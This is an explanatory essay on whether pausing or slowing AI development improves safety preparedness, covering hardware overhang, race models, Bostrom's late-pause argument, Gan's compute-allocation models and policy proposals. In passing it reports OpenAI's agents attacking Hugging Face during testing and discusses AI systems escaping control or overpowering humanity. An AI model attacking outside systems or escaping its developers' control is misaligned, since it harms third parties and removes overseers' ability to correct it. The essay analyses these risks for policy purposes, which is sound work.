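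An overhang could make advanced AI more dangerous when it arrives. *Pause For Thought* explains that gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems, whereas after a jump they might face an AI far more powerful than any they had seen. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team. An overhang can also make the delay much shorter than the pause. If dangerous AI was due in year 10, a five-year pause starting in year 5 would normally postpone it until year 15, but rapid catching up might bring it back to year 11.

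The history of other technologies shows little sign of this pattern. One researcher went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for an outside interruption followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped attempts to break it, and it improved little between 1939 and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars set a series of much faster records within two years. Even then, the record did not quite reach its pre-war trend.

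Governments may seldom lift a ban completely. For example, the rules on recombinant DNA were stricter after the 1974 moratorium than before it. Investors and researchers may also leave a field during a long ban. Chipmakers have less reason to improve AI chips if a major group of customers cannot use them fully.

These explanations fit a long ban better than a short pause. Few researchers would change careers because of a six-month pause, and chip factories would keep running. The lack of examples doesn't prove much either, since governments have rarely banned a technology and then allowed it again without restrictions. McAleese thinks governments might reduce the danger by slowing chip development as well, though he expects chipmakers to have strong reasons to resist.

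### When some developers continue

If only careful developers pause, careless ones may take the lead. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster with the DNA printer and a careless one 30%. If the careful company has an 80% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 14%. A pause that reduces its chance of finishing first to 50% raises the overall risk to 20%. Preparations made during the pause would have to cut both companies' risks by 30%, to 7% and 21%, to bring the overall risk back to 14%.

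*Pause For Thought* lists several problems that Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause in AI development, predicts one could cause. The least cautious researchers might work remotely for laboratories in countries that had not joined the pause, and the governments of those countries might invest heavily while they had a chance to catch up. Illegal laboratories might rent computers abroad. Enforcement would also become harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

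One answer is to limit the pause to the length of the lead. If careful developers are two years ahead, they can spend just under two years on safety and still finish first. Ideally they would pause shortly before dangerous AI becomes possible, when extra research time helps most. But they may not know how far ahead they are or how close the danger is, so they would have to leave a wide margin. Countries that pause could also lengthen their lead by refusing to export advanced chips to countries that don't, though this would work only until those countries could make their own.

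A smaller lead can increase or reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a risky technology. In each round, they can use it at once or wait and learn more. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both sides. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the state behind has little chance of winning, the state behind holds back unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the state behind is fairly close, it may take reckless risks to win, and the danger to both falls if it catches up.

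A pause by the leader can therefore raise or lower the risk. Between bitter enemies, a pause might be most dangerous if it let a state that was hopelessly behind get close enough to gamble but not to compete safely. Less hostility would help in either case, so negotiations during a pause could reduce the danger even if neither side improved its technology.

Better preparedness can also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose the fast version of a weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a slower version has a 5% chance. A state that finds 20% unacceptable builds the slower one. If a safety improvement cuts the risk of the fast version to 10%, the state may switch to it, doubling the risk from 5% to 10%. Stafford and his colleagues call this risk compensation. But once the state is using the fast version, further safety improvements do lower the risk.

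The danger of a race also depends on the rewards of winning and the number of competitors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model AI companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. An overhang that let small companies enter the race could therefore make every company less careful. In some conditions, mergers or binding commitments would improve the outcome, so a delay may be safer if it comes with rules that companies cannot easily abandon.

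### Preparation that goes out of date

Preparation can lose value not only through decay, as when stockpiled masks expire, but also because the technology it was designed for changes. For example, screening software that works on printers that make whole genes may fail to recognise dangerous sequences once new machines print them in short pieces, even if people maintain the software.

McAleese thinks this is a problem for AI safety research based on experiments with particular kinds of model. Researchers who choose the wrong kind may learn little that applies to the first superintelligence. When Belrose criticised the theoretical work done before GPT-3, Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right in *Superintelligence* and had described something like the direction research later took. Some early work may therefore stay useful much longer than the rest, but it is hard to predict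 which work will.

A pause may slow preparation if it restricts the experiments that safety researchers need. Belrose expected governments to make researchers seek approval for safety projects that might also make AI more capable. Exempting safety work would avoid some of this delay, but companies could try to pass off ordinary development as safety research.

On the other hand, preparation goes out of date mainly because the technology changes, and a pause can prevent that for a while. If no new DNA printers appear for five years, screening software written for the current ones will still work with them. An accidental delay may be less likely to keep safeguards current, because engineers stuck on one design may switch to another that needs different safeguards. After a long pause, an overhang could also bring several generations of new machines in quick succession, and engineers would have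 tested their safeguards only on machines from before the pause.

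## Which delays raise preparedness

Delays of the same length can add very different amounts of preparedness. Researchers may learn more from a year with a nearly finished machine than from five years of guessing at its design. A year in which nobody works on safeguards adds no preparedness, regardless of when it comes. How a delay ends also matters, because a delay with a fixed end date can end before the safeguards are ready.

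### A short pause late in development

Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, which considers only people now alive, makes a detailed case for pausing late. In its simplest model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before superintelligence arrives, and at a rate m₁ of about 0.07% a year after a successful launch. The probability p that a launch kills everyone shrinks at a rate r as safety work advances. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

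p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the reduction in risk saves more years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths that a successful launch would prevent. The saving grows with the remaining risk and with the speed at which it is falling. If safety work halves the risk every year, people should keep waiting until the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 5% of the risk each year, they should launch once the risk reaches 32%.

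In the *multiphase model*, the speed of safety work changes over time. In the first phase, nobody can build superintelligence yet, and researchers make moderate progress with theory and weaker systems. The second phase begins when a system is ready to launch. Researchers can then test it in confinement, look for its faults and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to its earlier speed for several years and finally becomes very slow.

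Suppose the risk is 40% when the system is ready. A year of work on the system halves the risk to 20%, and each later year removes only 5% of the remaining risk. The first year is worth waiting for because, when progress is that fast, people should wait until the risk falls to 3%. Once progress slows, they should launch at any risk below 32%, so the best pause lasts one year. In Bostrom's own calculations, which also give less weight to distant years and allow for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, the best pause is often a few months or a few years.

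In many of his scenarios, Bostrom also finds it best to hurry through the first phase before pausing. In the example above, five more years of early work might lower the starting risk from 40% to 31%, and so the risk after the pause from 20% to about 15%. But about 12% of the people now alive would die during those five years, so someone alive today would have a 73% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 78% on the faster route.

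The example also shows that the best choice depends heavily on whose interests count. The faster route is better for people now alive, but the slower one is more likely to leave any future generations. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that he chose one perspective among several and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But many people now alive care what happens to their grandchildren and to humanity, and even a little such concern changes how long it is best to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in his simplest model is about eight months. People who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait almost 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

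Another objection is that people may find ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his case for short delays depends partly on the assumption that medicine will improve slowly without superintelligence.

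The model's main weakness for assessing preparedness is that it uses a single number for all safety progress. A few months with a finished system might help researchers correct its faults, but would not be enough to negotiate a treaty or build vaccine factories. Those preparations have to happen during the first phase, which, under the model, it is often best to shorten. A late pause also requires developers to stop when the rewards of continuing are greatest. With leads of only a few months, no developer could pause alone for long without losing its lead.

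Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. This is a reason to wait until a pause would be more useful, although practice from an early pause might make a second one easier to organise.

### What the computing power does during a pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (November 2026), focuses on how a laboratory uses a delay. The laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The modelled period begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Half of the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

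Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from all later systems by a factor of e^S. If the laboratory gains m units of knowledge a month, a year's pause reduces the later danger by a factor of e^(12m). The table shows the total risk when the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and then develops AI at the original pace.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
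|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All for customers | about 57% |
| 5% for safety, as before | 40% |
| 55% for safety, including everything capability research had used | 15% |
| All for safety | 9% |

The paper gives all of these figures except the 57%, which follows from its formulas. In the model, the laboratory still learns at half the usual speed even when customers get everything, for example by studying systems already in use. If the laboratory learned nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%, because the existing system would be around for an extra year.

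Increasing the safety share from 5% to 55% makes learning only about 2.2 times as fast, because extra computing power has diminishing returns. This still reduces the risk from 40% to 15%, because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later. So in this model, a pause that only stops capability research misses much of the risk reduction it could achieve.

Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both safety and speed. The safety promise caps the danger in any month at about 1.6% for each of three companies. The speed promise is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore take up to 30 months.

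Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling (2^5.8 is roughly 57). Each halving takes about 2.9 months even if all the computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (using unrounded figures), which is within the 30-month limit. But if safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the danger ceiling and the time limit.

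This minimum is optimistic because it assumes the laboratory spends everything on safety, and so never develops the final system. Gan works out a plan that includes both safety research and development. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, while its computing power quadruples. It then repeats the original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spends the rest on safety. This plan lets the laboratory keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, but customers get nothing for 30 months. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, the paper does not establish whether any plan would work.

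#### When a later pause is better

In the main scenario, the best time to begin the pause is immediately. A later start is better only if it gives enough extra protection to outweigh the protection lost by waiting and any added danger from having a stronger system in existence during the pause. This might happen if stronger AI made safety research more productive or if old knowledge faded.

Gan finds that pausing immediately is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end but no knowledge becomes useless. If half of the knowledge becomes useless but productivity stays the same, the best time to start the pause is month 2, though this has almost no benefit over pausing immediately. If both happen, the best time is month 9, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Waiting much longer is dangerous because three-quarters of the risk comes in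 the last three months of full-speed development.

Bostrom's model favours a late pause more strongly than Gan's, partly because AI causes no catastrophe before launch in Bostrom's model. Waiting to pause until the system is ready therefore loses no protection. In Gan's model, systems can escape control while companies are still developing them, so some of the benefit of a late pause comes too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, which suggests the period before release is not safe, though the attack was far from a catastrophe.

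Most of the important inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year a rival would need to catch up, are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Another input, the 40% in the table, is the project's guess at the risk if outside assessors had to approve each company's safety case. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause. Other forecasts are much lower. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for extremely bad outcomes, though they do not ask about exactly the same thing.

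A lower starting risk wouldn't change the 0.57, because the paper's ceiling would fall in proportion. But the whole calculation depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. The paper's most useful result may be that a regulator needs a lower bound on that amount before making any promise about both safety and delay.

The effect of a delay also depends on who joins it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories under similar assumptions. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend development to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partway. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety, with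 no limit on speed, still leaves a risk of about 54%.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Besides making a technology safer, people can use extra time to find out how dangerous it is. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In *learning by doing*, people discover a technology's effects by developing it further or using it more widely. In *learning by waiting*, they keep its scale the same while information arrives over time. Learning by doing can spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits.

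Suppose the DNA printer has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and that running ten machines in supervised laboratories for a year has an 80% chance of revealing a flaw if there is one. If no flaw is found, the probability of one falls to about 17%, and regulators might then allow 100 machines. If regulators instead ban every machine for that year, they may still think the probability is 50% when it ends. Some flaws also appear only after prolonged use, such as one that develops after a machine has run for a year.

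Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who has to control a firm that may know more than the regulator, gain more from success than society does, and suffer less from failure. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm can expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged as information arrives. The cap guarantees society at least as good a result, on average, as the regulator could get by choosing the pace directly, whatever the firm knows or wants. No tax or other rule in the model can guarantee more.

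The cap works because the regulator only has to stop the firm from going too fast. The firm cares more about success than society does, so if the firm wants to wait for more information, society should want that too.

Of the rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. That predictability would have helped American clinics, whose deadline for adopting new medical codes kept changing. But the regulator in the model always acts in society's interest, while a real government might raise the limit for other reasons, such as an upcoming election.

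The result shows how to control the pace of expansion if waiting brings information or safeguards, but it doesn't show that going slowly makes people better prepared. If waiting brought neither, there would be no reason to spread the expansion over several years, though people could still expand in steps and stop if they found a problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't settle where the limit should be or how to enforce it.

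In June 2026 they judged that a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face the next month weakens the first reason but fits the second, since OpenAI discovered some of its agents' behaviour only by running them.

### Fixed dates and conditions

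Unlike a fixed-date delay, which ends whether or not anybody has prepared, a *conditional delay* ends when stated safeguards exist. For example, a government could allow sales of DNA printers only after an independent laboratory has confirmed that the machines will not print any sequence on a list of dangerous ones.

The two kinds of delay differ most when a lasting cause blocks preparation. The next table covers the 70 societies still unprepared after ten years. Of these, 50 are permanently blocked and 20 have a 60% chance of becoming prepared in each further decade.

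| Delay | Technology arrives in a prepared society | Technology arrives in an unprepared society | Technology never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Ten more years | 12 | 58 | 0 |
| Twenty more years | 17 | 53 | 0 |
| Conditional, never abandoned | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Conditional, half of those still unprepared give up each decade | 15 | 55 | 0 |

If societies keep to the condition, the technology never reaches an unprepared society, but for the 50 blocked societies the delay amounts to a permanent ban. If people lose patience, as in the last row, the blocked societies wait 20 years on average and then get the technology without the safeguards. In that case, the conditional delay leaves slightly fewer societies prepared than a fixed delay of 20 years.

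A condition can also remove an obstacle by giving people a reason to prepare. A company that can't sell its DNA printer without screening will pay for screening, even if safety earned it nothing before. Suppose this removes the obstacle in 20 of the 50 blocked societies, and each then has the same 60% chance per decade of becoming prepared as the others. The number that become prepared doubles, from 20 to 40 if the condition stays in place and from 15 to 30 if people often give up. The scientists who agreed to pause recombinant DNA work had a similar incentive, since credible safety rules let them return to their experiments.

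The same company also has a reason to press for an easier test, so the result depends on who writes the test and who judges whether the company has passed. The American pause on gain-of-function research ended when officials adopted a review procedure, but auditors later found the procedure's standards unclear. Bostrom thinks that allowing development only after it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to write precisely enough.

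His own model of safety tests shows the value and limits of making launch depend on test results. The true risk from a finished system could be one of seven equally likely values between 1% and 99%, averaging 50%. A system with risk p fails each test with probability p. Assuming no safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20% and a second to 12%, while a failure on the first test raises it to 80%. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, which a fixed date does not allow. But such tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they could not show that a system met a strict limit such as 1%.

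A strict condition can also make the delay very long if preparation is slow. The monthly risk ceiling in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is one such condition. Slowing development just enough to stay under it delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that instead fixes the share of computing power for each use keeps the dates the same but lets the risk vary. Someone who doesn't know how productive safety research is can therefore fix the length of the delay or the level of risk, but may be unable to fix both.

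Bostrom describes how a delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A swimmer who hesitates to enter cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Leaders might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived because they found the risks too frightening. Even patient leaders might keep extending the delay if each new group of them were healthy and had decades left to live, since each would have the same reason to wait. Competition would probably prevent this unless one organisation controlled the technology.

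How a delay ends depends partly on who imposes it. A pause by the leading developer ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a political movement against AI than from a technical decision. A well-enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. People who think a technology should never arrive may welcome a permanent ban, but their goal is different from gaining time to prepare.

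### What three proposals want the time for

The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 would leave about 14 years from July 2026, long enough for slow work such as treaties, new agencies and several rounds of vaccine development. But setting a target year does not assign the work to anyone. If governments put it off because they plan only as far as the next election, most of those years could pass before they started.

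In August the group published more specific options for the United States, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* summarises. One is a temporary halt to capability research, with all computing power going to customers. Another would make companies give at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. A third would make them use models at least nine months old for their own AI research. The last would limit each company to a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors.

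The second option makes it clearest who must use the time, because each company has to keep its safety researchers supplied and share their results. The first does least for preparation, since it gives the freed computing power to customers. The risk limit is conditional, but a monthly limit suits a short period better than a long one. If three companies each used their full allowance for a year, the total risk would be about 30%, but it would be much lower if they reached the limit only briefly.

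None of these American rules could delay superintelligence until 2040 without help from other countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A 14-year delay therefore needs an international agreement that survives several changes of government. Distrust between states hinders preparation, and it could also prevent or end the delay.

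Amodei asks for much less time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that slower gains in capability could provide a year or two for three kinds of technical work: making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, understanding what happens inside it, and testing it. AI companies would do most of this work, and they already have the staff and the models. He also thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, an extra year now would produce more safety research than it would have then.

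This plan depends less on slow political institutions, but fear of losing to a rival gives companies their own lasting reason to neglect safety. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. The evaluators could see whether a company was using the delay as it had promised. A delay of one or two years might make the models considerably safer while leaving hospitals, courts and treaties largely unchanged.

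The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that a society must be able to delay a technology before it can use the extra time. In two 2025 essays, *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* and *AI for AI Safety*, he uses *capability restraint* to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He lists it with two other abilities, developing AI safely and judging how risky it is, and wants people to use AI systems to improve all three. Restraint would be especially valuable while AI was strong enough to help with this work but still too weak to overpower humanity. Holding development in that range would give people more time to do the work with much better tools.

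Carlsmith's plan would use some of the time to improve restraint itself, for instance by developing better ways to check that other companies and countries have also stopped. Companies, governments and researchers would all have to contribute. The plan therefore has the same difficulty as Bostrom's late pause, since both need a way of stopping that works at the critical moment. If inspectors need three years to learn how to verify a halt and AI stays in the useful range for one year, they have to start at least two years before AI reaches that range.
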